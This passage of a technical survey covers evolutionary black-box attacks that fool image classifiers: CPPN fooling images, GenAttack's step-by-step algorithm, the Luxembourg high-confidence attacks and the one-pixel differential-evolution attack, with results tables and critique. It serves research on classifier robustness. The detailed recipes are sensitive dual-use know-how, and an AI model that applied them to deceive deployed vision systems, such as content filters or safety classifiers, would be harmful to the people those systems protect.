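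A sine of y produces repetition in the same way. As y runs from −1 to 1, sin(3πy) completes three cycles, which gives the image three identical horizontal bands. If a mutation changes the 3 to a 4, the image has four bands. Changing that one number alters almost every pixel but keeps the pattern regular.

Evolution changes the CPPN's weights, its connections and the function at each node. The first CPPNs have no nodes between input and output, and mutation adds nodes over time, so the search produces simple patterns before complicated ones.

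CPPNs can produce recognisable images. On the website PicBreeder, people evolve CPPN images by picking the ones they like. Some of the results look like objects, and AlexNet's top label for these was often related to the name the breeder had chosen. So if a search with CPPNs produces only unrecognisable images, the encoding is not the sole cause.

### Digits

On MNIST, both encodings succeeded almost immediately. In fewer than 50 generations, every run with the direct encoding found an image for each digit that LeNet labelled as that digit with at least 99.99% confidence. These images look like random noise to a person. By 200 generations, the median confidence was 99.99%.

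The CPPN runs produced their first images with 99.99% confidence within a few generations, and median confidence was also 99.99% by generation 200. These images contain strokes and bars but do not look like digits. Across 50 runs, images labelled "1" tended to have vertical bars, and images labelled "2" tended to have a horizontal bar in the lower half. The patterns for "3" and "8" resembled each other, perhaps because a 3 joined to its mirror image makes an 8. Independent runs would be unlikely to produce such similar patterns if the images were arbitrary, so evolution probably found features that LeNet uses to tell the digits apart.

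A 200-generation MNIST run takes about five minutes on a four-core computer, according to the notes reposted in *Fooling Code*, jimo17's copy of the original program. A 5,000-generation ImageNet run took about four days on 128 cores.

### Photographic classes

Nguyen and colleagues suspected that a network trained on a dataset as small as MNIST might be unusually easy to fool, so they repeated the search on AlexNet. They scored each evolved image by averaging AlexNet's confidence over ten of its crops and mirror images, so a pattern that worked only at one exact alignment would score poorly.

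The direct encoding did much worse here. After 20,000 generations, its median confidence over the 1,000 classes was 21.59%, although it reached 99% or more for 45 classes. With CPPNs, the median was 88.11% after only 5,000 generations.

AlexNet's median confidence was 60.3% on real photographs from the validation set, and 86.7% on those it labelled correctly. Rejecting every image below 88% confidence would therefore discard more than half of the correctly labelled photographs, but about half of the CPPN classes would still have an image that passed.

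People could not name the CPPN images without being told the label, but once told, they could often see a connection. The "starfish" image has the orange of a starfish and the blue of water, the "baseball" has red stitching on white, and the "remote control" has a grid of buttons. Within one run, related classes had similar images: one design scored highly for three kinds of lizard, and another for three kinds of small dog. A second run would produce different designs for the same classes. Nguyen and colleagues entered a selection of the images in a juried art exhibition at the University of Wyoming, where it won an award.

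### Why the encoding matters

A CNN's filters respond to local arrangements of pixels, such as edges and textures. Mutating a directly encoded image changes thousands of unrelated values at random, and most of the changes do nothing useful or cancel out. For a stripe to appear, many neighbouring values have to change together, which random mutation almost never achieves in one step. But mutating a CPPN moves, bends or repeats a stripe that is already there.

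The direct encoding scored low even though suitable pixel images existed for at least some classes. Nguyen and colleagues also made fooling images by gradient ascent, which uses the network's gradients to change all the pixel values in the direction that raises the target probability. For 20 example classes, this produced mostly unrecognisable images at 99.99% confidence. Evolution with the direct encoding could have produced the same kind of image, so if it failed on any of those classes, it was because the search did not find one.

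Gupta and colleagues repeated the experiment and confirmed that much of the gap came from the query budget. They ran both encodings at the original budgets and again at 50,000 queries per class, and added two newer networks: ResNet-50, a deeper CNN from 2015, and ViT-B/16, a vision transformer from 2020. A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and relates them to one another without the usual stack of convolutional layers. The figures are median confidences over 1,000 classes.

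| Network | Direct, 8,000 queries | CPPN, 2,000 queries | Direct, 50,000 queries | CPPN, 50,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 25.89% | 90.81% | 99.91% | 99.15% |
| ResNet-50 | 28.67% | 51.62% | 79.51% | 81.82% |
| ViT-B/16 | 95.08% | 79.48% | 99.49% | 92.41% |

The AlexNet figures at the original budgets are close to those from 2014, which is good evidence that the first results were sound. But with 50,000 queries per class, CPPNs lose their advantage on AlexNet and nearly all of it on ResNet-50. On the transformer, the direct encoding scores higher at both budgets, though it also had four times as many queries at the original budgets. The large gap in 2014 was therefore specific to CNNs and small budgets.

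CPPNs also take far more computing time per query. On AlexNet, the 50,000-query run took 74 hours with CPPNs and under two hours with the direct encoding. Someone who pays for each query has a reason to prefer CPPNs against a CNN, but someone with free access to the classifier may do better with the direct encoding.

Gupta and colleagues then tried a simpler method, SPOOF, which does not use a population. It starts from a black image and repeatedly sets one colour value of one random pixel to a random level, keeping the change if the target label's probability rises. An earlier method that used differential evolution to place a few pixels on a blank image had failed on ImageNet. With 50,000 queries per class, SPOOF reached median confidences of 96.85% on AlexNet, 98.02% on ResNet-50 and 99.61% on ViT-B/16, while changing less than 4% of the image.

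The medians don't reflect a minority of difficult classes, which lowered SPOOF's mean confidence to 75% on AlexNet and 80% on ResNet-50, compared with 99% on the transformer. SPOOF did worst when it started from random static instead of a black or white image. The direct encoding always starts from static, which may partly explain why it struggles on ResNet-50.

These experiments show that the weakness persisted for at least two generations of networks after AlexNet. But ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 are well behind the best current systems, and the results for the three networks show no simple trend to extrapolate. ResNet-50 was harder to fool than AlexNet with either original encoding, while ViT-B/16 was the easiest of the three to fool with static.

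### Repeated patterns and difficult classes

Many of the CPPN images from 2014 repeat one motif. Nguyen and colleagues tested whether the extra copies raised AlexNet's confidence or were only a by-product of CPPNs, which readily produce repetition. When they erased some of the copies by hand, confidence fell in many cases, though only slightly, which means the extra copies had been adding to the score.

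They took this as a sign that the network relies more on small and medium-sized features than on an object's overall structure. A real remote control has a limited number of buttons, so a network that had learned its layout should lose confidence when the buttons repeat endlessly. The argument is limited because the drops were small, since a few copies were often enough for a high score. Still, the image with endless buttons tended to score slightly better than the edited version, when it should have scored worse if layout mattered much.

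CPPN evolution had the most trouble with classes 157 to 286, which are dogs and cats. One of the two explanations Nguyen and colleagues offered is that ImageNet has many dog and cat classes, so the network saw more pictures of these animals than of most other things and may have learned them better. If so, more training data would make a network harder to fool.

Alternatively, the classes may compete with each other. Softmax gives "Japanese spaniel" a high probability only if similar breeds score much lower, but generic dog features raise the scores of all these breeds. If the target's logit is 2 above each rival's and the other classes are negligible, the target's probability is 88% with one rival, 42% with ten and 7% with 100. More classes would then reduce the confidence in any one label, but the network could still be almost certain that a meaningless pattern was some kind of dog.

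The explanations could both be true, and the published scores are not enough to tell them apart. Adding up the probabilities of all the dog classes for each failed image would help. A high total would point to competition between labels, while a low total would suggest that the network was harder to fool about dogs.

### Fooling a second network

An image evolved against one network might receive its label only because of an accident of that network's training. Nguyen and colleagues tested this with pairs of networks that had the same design and training data but different random starting weights. They evolved CPPN images against each network in a pair and ran them through the other, using 300 images per network for MNIST and 1,000 for ImageNet.

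| Result, averaged over both directions | MNIST | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Both networks gave the same top label | 46.0% | 64.4% |
| Both gave the same label with at least 99% confidence | 27.3% | 6.1% |
| Share of same-label images that scored higher on the original network | 92.2% | 96.6% |

By chance, a second network would agree with the first on about 10% of images for ten digits and 0.1% for 1,000 ImageNet classes, so the images clearly rely on something that separately trained networks share. On MNIST, images of "9", "6" and "2" transferred best, and different runs had produced similar designs for them. The second network gave the same label with full confidence much less often than it gave the same label at all, particularly on ImageNet. Each image seems to combine features that both networks respond to with details that work only on the network it was evolved against.

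Transfer was weaker between networks with different designs. AlexNet gave the same top label to 20.7% of the images evolved against GoogLeNet, a deeper CNN, and GoogLeNet gave the same top label to 17.3% of those evolved against AlexNet. Both rates are far above chance, but most of the images did not transfer.

This suggests combining several networks as a defence, so that an image has to fool them all. Nguyen and colleagues tried averaging the confidence of AlexNet, GoogLeNet and CaffeNet, a close variant of AlexNet. They then evolved images against the average. After 4,000 generations, 231 of the 1,000 classes had an image with at least 90% average confidence. An average that high requires at least 70% from every network, so these images fooled all three. Nguyen and colleagues also tried retraining networks on fooling images, which helped on ImageNet but not on MNIST.

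The median over all classes was 65.2%, which Nguyen and colleagues call high. But two networks at 98% and a third near zero also average about 65%, and two of the three, AlexNet and CaffeNet, had almost the same design. For many classes, evolution may have fooled those two while making little progress on GoogLeNet. Averaging made the search harder but not impossible, and three less similar networks would have been a better test.

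### From static to readable digits

In a smaller study, *Adversarial image generation using genetic algorithms with black-box technique*, Pérez and Pons attacked an MNIST CNN with 34,826 parameters. They used a simple GA with single-point crossover and produced both unrecognisable and recognisable images.

The GA started from static and used the target digit's probability as fitness. For each of the ten digits, it found an image that the classifier assigned to that digit with about 98% confidence or more. This adds little to the 2014 result, except to show that a GA with crossover and no archive can also find such images.

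To get recognisable images, Pérez and Pons started from real digits. One version of their GA changed only pixels outside the digit, which left it readable among scattered dots, and another changed the intensity of the digit's own strokes. Both stopped as soon as the label changed, so the new labels had confidences of only about 35% to 64%. When they let the GA change both kinds of pixel and aim for a chosen label, it turned each digit into nine images, one for each of the other classes, and the network assigned each image to its chosen class with over 98% confidence. They judged that all of these images could be read without much difficulty.

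They also ran the process in reverse, removing pixels from a correctly labelled digit for as long as the label stayed the same. Fitness was the number of pixels left, with fewer being better, so the search needed only the network's label, not its probabilities. For some digits, two pixels or fewer were enough to keep the label. This is less surprising given that the network has to give even a blank image some label, and the search did not require the network to be confident.

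The GA then started from the two-dot image labelled "7" and added pixels from a picture of a 0, varying their brightness and keeping only additions that left the label at "7". The result looks like a smudged 0, but the network classifies it as a 7. Fitness again depends on a pixel count, which avoids the plateau that a label-only classifier normally creates.

Pérez and Pons report one result per digit or pair of digits. These results show that such images exist for one small network, but not how often the GA succeeds or how many queries it needs.

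### Evolving the input to a generative network

A third encoding produces recognisable images from the start. The GA by Nesmachnow and Toutouh evolves a latent vector, the list of random numbers from which a generative network produces an image. That network is half of a generative adversarial network (GAN). It learned to generate images by competing against a second network, which learned to distinguish them from real ones.

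A latent vector has 100 numbers for MNIST-style digits and 80 for CIFAR-10-style objects, compared with 784 and 3,072 pixel values. Changing one number might alter the slant of a digit or the thickness of its strokes. The search therefore moves among pictures that mostly look like the requested class, looking for one that the classifier gets wrong.

Nesmachnow and Toutouh ran the GA 30 times per class for 400 generations, with populations of 50 for digits and 100 for objects. With the second of their two fitness functions, 75% of the object images received a wrong label, compared with the 35% already reported for digits. Both figures are percentages of all the images generated during the search, not the percentage of runs that succeeded. Once a run finds an image that fools the classifier, that image's offspring are likely to fool it too, and each one that does adds to the count. A multistart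 local search with the same number of evaluations also did well, though the GA's totals were 28% higher for digits and 36% higher for objects.

The totals for each digit ranged from 1,698 wrongly labelled 9s to 108,399 wrongly labelled 3s. The classifier's confidence in the wrong label was also lower than in the 2014 experiments, exceeding 90% for 21% of the mislabelled 3s and 29% of the mislabelled airplanes. This is partly because the fitness function rewards a near-tie between the top two labels.

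Nesmachnow and Toutouh conclude that object classifiers are more vulnerable than digit classifiers. The object and digit tests also used different generative networks and classifier designs, and the object classifier was already less accurate, at 94.4% compared with more than 99% for the digit classifier.

With this encoding, the correct label is the class that the generative network was instructed to draw. If the network draws a malformed 3 that looks like a 9, and the classifier labels it "9", the result counts as an error even though a person might make the same mistake. Selection favours such images because they lower the probability of "3" as effectively as a clear 3 that exploits a real weakness in the classifier. Nesmachnow and Toutouh state that people could correctly classify all the generated images, which is a strong claim for 1.5 million digits. Showing a random sample of the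 mislabelled images to people who did not know the intended class would give a more convincing figure.

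## Evolving a small change to an existing picture

A wrong label is easier to identify when a search starts from a correctly labelled photograph than when it generates its own pictures, because the original label still applies as long as the change stays small. The search evolves a perturbation that has to make the classifier choose a wrong label without changing the picture much.

### GenAttack step by step

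GenAttack, the 2018 GA by Alzantot and colleagues, needs a photograph, a target label and an L-infinity limit, written δ below. It works as follows:

1. Make several copies of the photograph and add a random number between −δ and δ to every value in each copy.
2. Show the copies to the classifier and compute the fitness of each one, which is the log odds of the target label.
3. Find the fittest image, called the elite. If the classifier gives it the target label, stop and return it. Otherwise, copy it unchanged into the next generation.
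4. Draw two parents, with each image's chance proportional to exp(fitness / τ), where τ is the temperature.
5. Build a child by taking each value from one parent or the other at random, with odds that depend on the parents' fitness.
6. Mutate the child. Each value has a chance ρ of receiving a random number between −αδ and αδ.
7. If a value is now more than δ from the original photograph, move it back to the limit.
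8. Repeat steps 4 to 7 until the next generation is full, then return to step 2.

The program draws the two parents independently, so it can pick the same image twice, and the child is then a mutated copy of that image. The search stops at the first image classified as the target label, so that label may score only slightly higher than the runner-up.

### The crossover rule in the paper and in the code

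The paper says that the first parent should supply each value with probability

fitness1 / (fitness1 + fitness2)

This favours the worse parent when fitness is negative. The problem affects the whole search, because the log odds do not rise above zero until the classifier chooses the target label. It also tends to get worse as the search approaches success. If an image with a fitness of −0.1 were paired with one at −2, the better image would supply less than 5% of their child.

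The code that Alzantot and colleagues released does not have this fault. It weights the parents by their selection probabilities from step 4, which are always positive, so the fitter parent supplies more of the child. The published results probably came from a rule like this. The code also differs from the printed algorithm in several other ways.

| Step | Paper | Released code |
|---|---|---|
| First generation | Changes every value | Changes a share equal to the mutation rate, 10% in the main ImageNet example |
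| Check for success | Looks only at the fittest image | Looks at every image |
| Crossover weights | Fitness | Selection probabilities |
| Limit on size | Applies to the stored image | Applies only to the image the classifier sees |
| Plateau | 100 generations without better fitness | 100 or 300 generations without a better margin, depending on how close the target is to winning |

The check for success matters because another class can still score higher than the target for the image with the highest log odds, even when a different image in the population already has the target label. The printed algorithm would overlook that successful image.

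The code's default temperature of 0.1 makes selection very strong. If the elite leads each of five other images by 0.3 in log odds, it has an 80% chance of being drawn as each parent, so about 64% of the children have the elite as both parents. The GA then mostly mutates its best image and keeps any improvement. Alzantot and colleagues tested different population sizes and mutation rates but did not report a run without crossover, so crossover's contribution is unclear.

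### One generation by hand

A toy classifier with two classes and four grey pixels shows what crossover can do. Every pixel starts at 0.5, the limit is 0.05, and the other class's logit is always zero. The target's logit is

4x1 − 4x2 + 2x3 − 2x4 − 0.5

This gives −0.5 for the original picture, and softmax turns it into a target probability of 0.378. With two classes, the classifier picks the target class once its logit is above zero. The log odds equal the logit, so the logit is also the fitness.

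Suppose the first generation has four images, A to D. To keep the arithmetic simple, every pixel value has changed by the full 0.05, either up (+) or down (−).

| Image | Changes to pixels 1 to 4 | Target logit | Target probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | none | −0.5 | 0.378 |
| A | + + + − | −0.3 | 0.426 |
| B | + − − + | −0.3 | 0.426 |
| C | + + − − | −0.5 | 0.378 |
| D | − + + − | −0.7 | 0.332 |

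None of the four has the target label. A and B tie for first, and the program keeps A as the elite. At a temperature of 0.1, A and B each have a 46% chance of selection per draw, C has 6% and D has 1%. The two parents are therefore A and B, in either order, 43% of the time.

B has the right changes to pixels 1 and 2, and A has the right changes to pixels 3 and 4. A child that inherits all four of these has the changes + − + −. Its logit is 0.1 and its target probability is 0.525, so the search has succeeded.

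The algorithm mutates the child before the classifier evaluates it. If the mutation adds 0.02 to the third pixel, that pixel goes from 0.55 to 0.57, and clipping returns it to 0.55. If the mutation subtracts 0.03 instead, the pixel ends at 0.52 and the target probability is 0.51, which is still high enough.

A and B both have the right change at pixel 1, and each of the other three pixels has an even chance of coming from the right parent, so only one in eight of their children gets all four changes right. Another one in eight gets + + − +, which has a target probability of 0.332, lower than either parent's.

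Crossover may also work less well against a CNN than against the toy classifier. In the toy classifier, each pixel's effect on the logit doesn't depend on the other pixels, so good changes from two parents always combine well. In a CNN, a pixel's effect depends on its neighbours, so choosing every value separately can break up a pattern that worked in one parent.

### Small populations, coarse grids and decaying mutation

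A photograph has far more values than this example, and a plain GA needs many queries to improve them. GenAttack uses three techniques to reduce the number of queries.

The first is a population of only six. The elite already has a score, so each generation needs five new queries. A budget of 11,000 queries therefore allows about 2,200 generations, compared with about 110 for a population of 100. Alzantot and colleagues tried several sizes on 20 images. Larger populations needed fewer generations but more queries, and six was a reasonable compromise. A sample of 20 images is too small to show that six is better than, say, five or eight.

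The second device is a coarse grid. Inception-v3, the ImageNet CNN in the tests, takes images of 299 × 299 pixels, which have 268,203 colour values. GenAttack evolves a 96 × 96 grid of changes, with 27,648 values, and enlarges it to full size before adding it to the photograph. The enlargement is bilinear, so each pixel's change is a weighted average of the nearest grid values. If two neighbouring grid points have changes of +0.05 and −0.01, a pixel halfway between them changes by +0.02. An average always lies between the smallest and largest values averaged, so the enlarged change stays within the limit.

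Besides shortening the list of values, the grid makes neighbouring pixels change together, which may affect a CNN more than independent changes would. If a filter averages nine pixels and each independently changes by +0.05 or −0.05, most of the changes cancel, and the average typically moves by about 0.017. If all nine share one change, the average moves by the full 0.05. Experiments in *Yet another but more efficient black-box adversarial attack* (2019) give some support to this explanation. Random noise made of uniform tiles disrupted CNNs, and the same tile size worked best for every network and noise strength tested.

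Other searches build in similar structure. *Black-box adversarial attacks using Evolution Strategies* (2021) evolves a small image and enlarges it by copying each value into a square block. Blocks of 4 × 4 pixels would cut the number of values to evolve by a factor of 16. *An Evolutionary, Gradient-Free, Query-Efficient, Black-Box Algorithm for Generating Adversarial Instances* (2022) works at full size but starts from vertical stripes one pixel wide, with every value at the upper or lower limit, and mutates square patches. It starts from stripes because of an earlier finding that CNNs are especially vulnerable to such patterns.

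The third device is a mutation rate that falls when the search stalls. If n is the number of plateaus so far, the settings are

ρ = max(0.1, 0.5 × 0.9ⁿ) and α = max(0.15, 0.4 × 0.9ⁿ)

At first, half the grid values in each child mutate by up to 0.02, or about 5 steps out of 255. Large early mutations find a promising direction quickly, and smaller ones later do less damage to a good image. Alzantot and colleagues found that this schedule needed fewer queries than any fixed rate they tried. However, the mutation rate ρ reaches its minimum only after 16 plateaus, or at least 1,600 generations without progress. A typical ImageNet run lasts about 2,200 generations, so many runs probably succeed while the rate is still well above its minimum.

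### GenAttack's results in 2018

Alzantot and colleagues attacked undefended networks using 1,000 MNIST images, 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and 100 ImageNet photographs, all of which the networks had classified correctly. They gave each image a random target label and allowed up to 100,000 queries per image on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and a million on ImageNet.

| Test | Largest change per value | Success rate | Median queries |
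|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.30 | 100% | 996 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.05 | 96.5% | 804 |
| ImageNet, without the grid or the decaying mutation | 0.05 | 100% | 97,493 |
| ImageNet, with both | 0.05 | 100% | 11,081 |

These figures were striking for a targeted black-box attack in 2018, when the best-known alternative, ZOO, needed about two million queries on the smaller datasets.

The medians cover only successful attacks. Excluding failures hardly changes the CIFAR-10 median, because only 35 of the 1,000 attacks failed, but it leaves out most of the queries. If each failure used its full 100,000 queries, the failures alone would add 3,500 queries per attempted image to the average, more than four times the median. Both ImageNet versions succeeded every time, so the comparison between them includes every attack.

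The grid and the decaying mutation together cut the median number of queries on ImageNet by a factor of nearly nine. Alzantot and colleagues did not publish a median for each device alone, so we can't tell from the table which one helped more. The instructions released with their code suggest that the mutation rate also differed. The example without the two devices mutates only 0.5% of values in each child, while the adaptive version starts by mutating half of them. In those examples, getting a photograph of a squirrel classified as a "parking meter" took 74,171 queries without the devices and 11,696 with them.

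The paper describes the changes to the images as visually imperceptible. This is plausible for the photographs, where no pixel value changes by more than 13 out of 255. On MNIST the limit is about 77, which is enough to put visible grey speckle on a black background, although the digit remains readable.

### Asking for high confidence

A group at the University of Luxembourg set a harder goal than GenAttack's. GenAttack stops as soon as the target label ranks first, which can happen at a low probability when there are 1,000 classes. The Luxembourg algorithm normally continues until the target's probability passes a threshold, such as 0.75 or 0.95. Even the 0.75 threshold puts the target well ahead, because no other class can then have a probability above 0.25.

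Chitic, Leprévost and Bernard began with the small pictures of CIFAR-10 in *A proof of concept on two scenarii to deceive humans and machines*. Chitic's doctoral thesis, *Evolutionary Algorithm-based Adversarial Attacks Against Image Classification Convolutional Neural Networks*, describes the full method. The first generation consists of identical copies of the photograph, without the random noise that GenAttack adds. The program scores the images, keeps the ten best unchanged and discards the worse half of the population. It replaces the discarded half with mutated copies of the survivors, and also mutates half of the images ranked between the ten best and the discarded half.

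Most mutations change a few randomly chosen pixels by a small fixed step, but occasionally one changes many pixels at once. Another type of mutation brightens or darkens a circular area. For crossover, two images swap a randomly placed rectangle. Unlike GenAttack's crossover, this keeps neighbouring pixels together, so a local pattern that works in one image can move to another intact.

One of Chitic's CIFAR-10 runs changed the classifier's label for an image from "dog" to "horse". The probability of "horse" rose from about 0.000006 to 0.5 in 26 generations, making the two labels equally likely, and reached 0.9 after 32 generations and 0.95 after 34. Progress was almost steady in log odds, which rose by 12 in the first 26 generations and by 3 in the last eight.

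Chitic also tried to make the classifier's output as uncertain as possible by aiming for a probability of 0.1 for each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. This took between 142 and 552 generations per picture. For a picture of a dog, the probability of "cat" began to rise after about 20 generations and overtook that of "dog", and "horse" followed after about 80. The ten final probabilities were between 0.083 and 0.107.

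In *Evolutionary Algorithm-based images, humanly indistinguishable and adversarial against Convolutional Neural Networks*, Chitic, Topal and Leprévost ran 4,500 targeted attacks on VGG-16, a 16-layer CNN trained on CIFAR-10. They used 50 pictures from each of the ten classes and attacked each picture once for each of the nine wrong labels. With a threshold of 0.95 and a limit of 7,000 generations, 98% of the attacks succeeded.

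Their algorithm needed 8% to 25% fewer generations than a more conventional one in tests on four pictures. However, it changes 150 of its 160 images in each generation, while the conventional version changes at most 32. To turn a bird into a "cat", their algorithm took 1,629 generations on average and the conventional one took 2,173. If every changed image requires one query, that is about 244,000 queries for their algorithm and at most 70,000 for the conventional one. The new design saves time when a graphics processor can score a whole population at once, but it would be more expensive to use with a service that charges per query.

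### Ten ImageNet networks

Topal, Chitic and Leprevost applied the method to ImageNet in *One evolutionary algorithm deceives humans and ten convolutional neural networks*. Chitic describes the experiment, which used ten pairs of an original and a target class, such as llama and agama (a lizard), with ten photographs per pair. Each of the ten CNNs faced 100 attacks. To succeed, an attack had to raise the target class's probability to 0.75 within 10,000 generations.

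For this test, the group reduced the population from 160 to 40. In trials on VGG16, a population of 40 needed 31% more generations than one of 160 but finished in just over a quarter of the time, which is consistent with the use of small populations in GenAttack.

| Network | Parameters (millions) | Target reached 0.75 | Target was top label | Mean generations to 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 138 | 99% | 100% | 3,893 |
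| MobileNet | 4 | 99% | 99% | 2,122 |
| VGG19 | 144 | 98% | 100% | 4,126 |
| ResNet50 | 26 | 96% | 99% | 3,535 |
| ResNet152 | 60 | 96% | 99% | 3,466 |
| DenseNet121 | 8 | 92% | 95% | 3,477 |
| ResNet101 | 45 | 91% | 98% | 3,154 |
| DenseNet169 | 14 | 91% | 96% | 3,172 |
| DenseNet201 | 20 | 86% | 96% | 3,293 |
| NASNetMobile | 4 | 80% | 86% | 3,935 |

Across all ten networks, 92.8% of attacks reached the threshold and 96.8% at least made the target the top label. The generation counts exclude failed attacks, as GenAttack's medians do.

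NASNetMobile was the hardest to fool. The search missed the threshold in 20 of 100 attacks on it, and in 14 of those the target never became the top label. On DenseNet201, the target did become the top label in ten of the 14 failures, but with too little confidence. Size does not explain the differences, because MobileNet and NASNetMobile both have about four million parameters. Chitic notes that the more accurate networks tended to be harder to fool, but does not claim that accuracy was the cause.

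The ranking also depends on when the search stops. With a limit of 5,000 generations, VGG19 would have been the second most resistant network, with a 71% success rate against it. By 10,000 generations, that rate had risen to 98%. Progress against both VGG networks was slow for about 3,000 generations and then accelerated sharply. A low success rate may therefore mean only that the search needed more time.

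In runs on one photograph of a llama, the first wrong label was "Arabian camel" for three of four networks, with a probability between 0.35 and 0.49, and "frilled lizard" for the fourth. When "agama" later became the top label, its probability was only between 0.11 and 0.24, so a search that stopped there, as GenAttack does, would have returned a weak result. These runs continued until its probability reached 0.75.

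The Luxembourg search took 2,712 generations on average to make the target the top label. With 30 new images per generation, that is roughly 81,000 queries, about seven times GenAttack's median on ImageNet. The comparison is loose because it sets a mean against a median and the networks differ. The Luxembourg search also used no coarse grid and changed pixel values by only one step out of 255 at a time.

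The evidence that people would not notice the changes is weaker than the evidence on the labels. The fitness function can penalize the size of the change, but the group set the penalty's weight to zero in this experiment. The changes to images that reached 0.75 had an average L2 size of 3,132, or about 8 steps out of 255 per value. Chitic reports that the changes were unnoticeable "at least according to the paper authors". A test of whether other people could tell the originals from the altered copies would be more convincing.

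### High-resolution pictures

ImageNet classifiers typically shrink a photograph before labelling it, often to 224 × 224 pixels. An attacker who submits a full-size picture needs a change that still works after shrinking. The search also has more values to set, about 86 times as many for a photograph of 1,824 × 2,364 pixels as for one of 224 × 224.

Chitic tried to evolve the change directly at full size, but after 48 hours the search had not reached a probability of 0.55 for the target class on any of the ten networks. The target's probability had grown by a factor of 1.7 to 5.5, though from a very low starting point.

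An indirect method worked much better. The program shrinks the photograph, evolves an adversarial version at the small size and enlarges the result to the original size. It then shrinks the enlarged picture, as the classifier would, and checks the label. Chitic tested ten pictures on the ten networks, with ten runs for each combination, a threshold of 0.55 and a limit of 35,000 generations. No value in the small image could change by more than 16 steps. Of the 1,000 runs, 900 succeeded, taking 8,314 generations and 81 minutes on average.

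Resizing weakens the attack because enlarging and then shrinking an image does not restore it exactly. The largest fall in the target's probability during a run averaged 0.04 on VGG16 but 0.36 on DenseNet169. The small image therefore has to exceed the threshold by a margin that depends on the network.

The full-size results look good from a distance but blurry up close, because shrinking an image discards fine detail that enlarging can't restore. Chitic found the same blur in unaltered photographs resized the same way, so the evolved noise did not cause it. Someone who compared the result with the original at full size could still see the difference, so the method does not fully meet the goal of an unnoticeable change.

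GenAttack enlarges only the change, which it makes on a coarse grid, and adds it to the untouched photograph. Doing the same in Chitic's method, which enlarges the whole altered picture, would keep the photograph's fine detail, and shrinking the result should give nearly the same small image as before. The attack would still have to work after the resizing, and the enlarged noise might be visible on smooth areas such as sky.

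### Work from 2025 and 2026

Research on changes to whole images has continued, although not all the newer searches are GAs. *Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies* (2025) applies a related population method to black-box attacks. The candidates drift towards an average of their positions, weighted in favour of the better ones, while random noise keeps the search exploring new positions. This average of the whole population replaces the crossover of two parents.

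The 2026 GA by Zarzecki and Arabas, described earlier, also changes whole CIFAR-10 pictures. Even with a moderate penalty, it succeeded less often than GenAttack, although any wrong label counted as a success and each pixel value could change by twice as much. The two studies attacked different networks, so the comparison doesn't show that GenAttack is the better algorithm. It suggests that a GA's success on small pictures depends heavily on its settings and on the classifier.

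The Luxembourg experiments described above involved only CNNs, and Leprévost, Topal and Mancellari (2025) do not consider transformers either. In the fooling-image experiments of Gupta and colleagues, a vision transformer responded to evolved static very differently from two CNNs, so the findings may not carry over to transformers.

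## Evolving changes to one or a few pixels

GenAttack and the Luxembourg algorithm spread small changes over a whole photograph. Sparse attacks instead limit the L0 size, here the number of pixels that change, and usually let each of those pixels take any colour.

### One pixel as five numbers

Su, Vargas and Sakurai allowed only one pixel to change in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks* (2017). Each candidate is a list of five numbers: the pixel's column, its row, and its new red, green and blue values. A CIFAR-10 picture has 1,024 pixels and each can take about 16.8 million colours, so there are about 17 billion possible changes. That is far too many to try them all, but five numbers are much easier to evolve than the 27,648 values in GenAttack's grid.

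The search uses differential evolution (DE) with a population of 400 and at most 100 generations, or about 40,000 queries. The initial pixel positions are random, and the initial colour values come from a normal distribution with a mean of 128 and a standard deviation of 127. Nearly a third of these values fall outside the legal range of 0 to 255, so if a program clips them to the nearest limit, many colour channels start at exactly 0 or 255.

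In each generation, the program makes one child for every place in the population. It draws three candidates at random, r1, r2 and r3, and computes

child = x(r1) + 0.5 × [x(r2) − x(r3)]

| | Column | Row | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r1 | 10 | 20 | 200 | 50 | 30 |
| r2 | 16 | 12 | 240 | 90 | 10 |
| r3 | 12 | 18 | 180 | 110 | 50 |
| Half of r2 − r3 | 2 | −3 | 30 | −10 | −20 |
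| Child | 12 | 17 | 230 | 40 | 10 |

This child turns the pixel at column 12, row 17 a strong red. The program runs the classifier on the altered image, then keeps whichever is fitter, the child or the candidate that already holds its place in the population. On CIFAR-10, fitness was the probability of the target label. On ImageNet, a candidate was fitter if the classifier gave the true class a lower probability.

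Early in a run the candidates are far apart, and half the difference between two of them is typically about six pixels in each direction. Once the population gathers around a promising pixel, the differences in position shrink and the search mostly adjusts the colour. Su and colleagues found that fitness sometimes changed smoothly and sometimes jumped between two generations. A jump would be expected when a child lands on a much more sensitive pixel.

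This is not a genetic algorithm in the strict sense, because fitter candidates are no more likely to become parents, and the arithmetic produces new values instead of recombining the parents' own. Many versions of DE add a crossover step, in which the child takes some of its values from the candidate it competes with, but Su and colleagues left this out. Selection happens only when the child competes with that one candidate, so a strong candidate can't take over the population as quickly as in GenAttack.

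### How often one pixel is enough

The most quoted result is a success rate of 67.97% on CIFAR-10, averaged over three CNNs. The pictures came from an altered version of the test set on the machine-learning competition website Kaggle. That version includes rotated, clipped and blurred pictures, and some with random bad pixels. Su and colleagues also kept pictures that the networks had already classified wrongly, and took each network's own prediction as the label to change.

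They then repeated the test on the original CIFAR-10 images, using only those that the networks classified correctly.

| Success rate | All-convolutional network | Network in Network | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered images, any wrong label | 68.71% | 71.66% | 63.53% |
| Altered images, one chosen label | 19.82% | 23.15% | 16.48% |
| Original images, any wrong label | 22.60% | 35.20% | 31.40% |
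| Original images, one chosen label | 3.41% | 4.78% | 5.63% |

The figures for the original images better show how often changing one pixel makes a classifier mislabel an image it had classified correctly. The attack failed on about two-thirds or more of these images, yet Su and colleagues conclude from the figures that one pixel is enough for "most of the natural images".

The wrongly classified pictures explain only part of the gap. The all-convolutional network had an accuracy of 85.6%, so it may have misclassified about 14% of its pictures before the attack. Even if the attack had succeeded on all of those, it would still have needed to succeed on about 63% of the rest to reach the overall rate of 68.71%. Altering the pictures probably made the networks less certain and easier to fool. Su and colleagues also retrained the networks for the second test and made small changes to two of the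 designs.

The average confidence in the wrong label also fell, from 68–79% on the altered images to 54–60% on the originals. This is weak evidence that the networks were more robust, because the stopping rule had changed too. The first search continued until confidence in the target label reached 90%, while the second stopped as soon as a wrong label overtook the original label.

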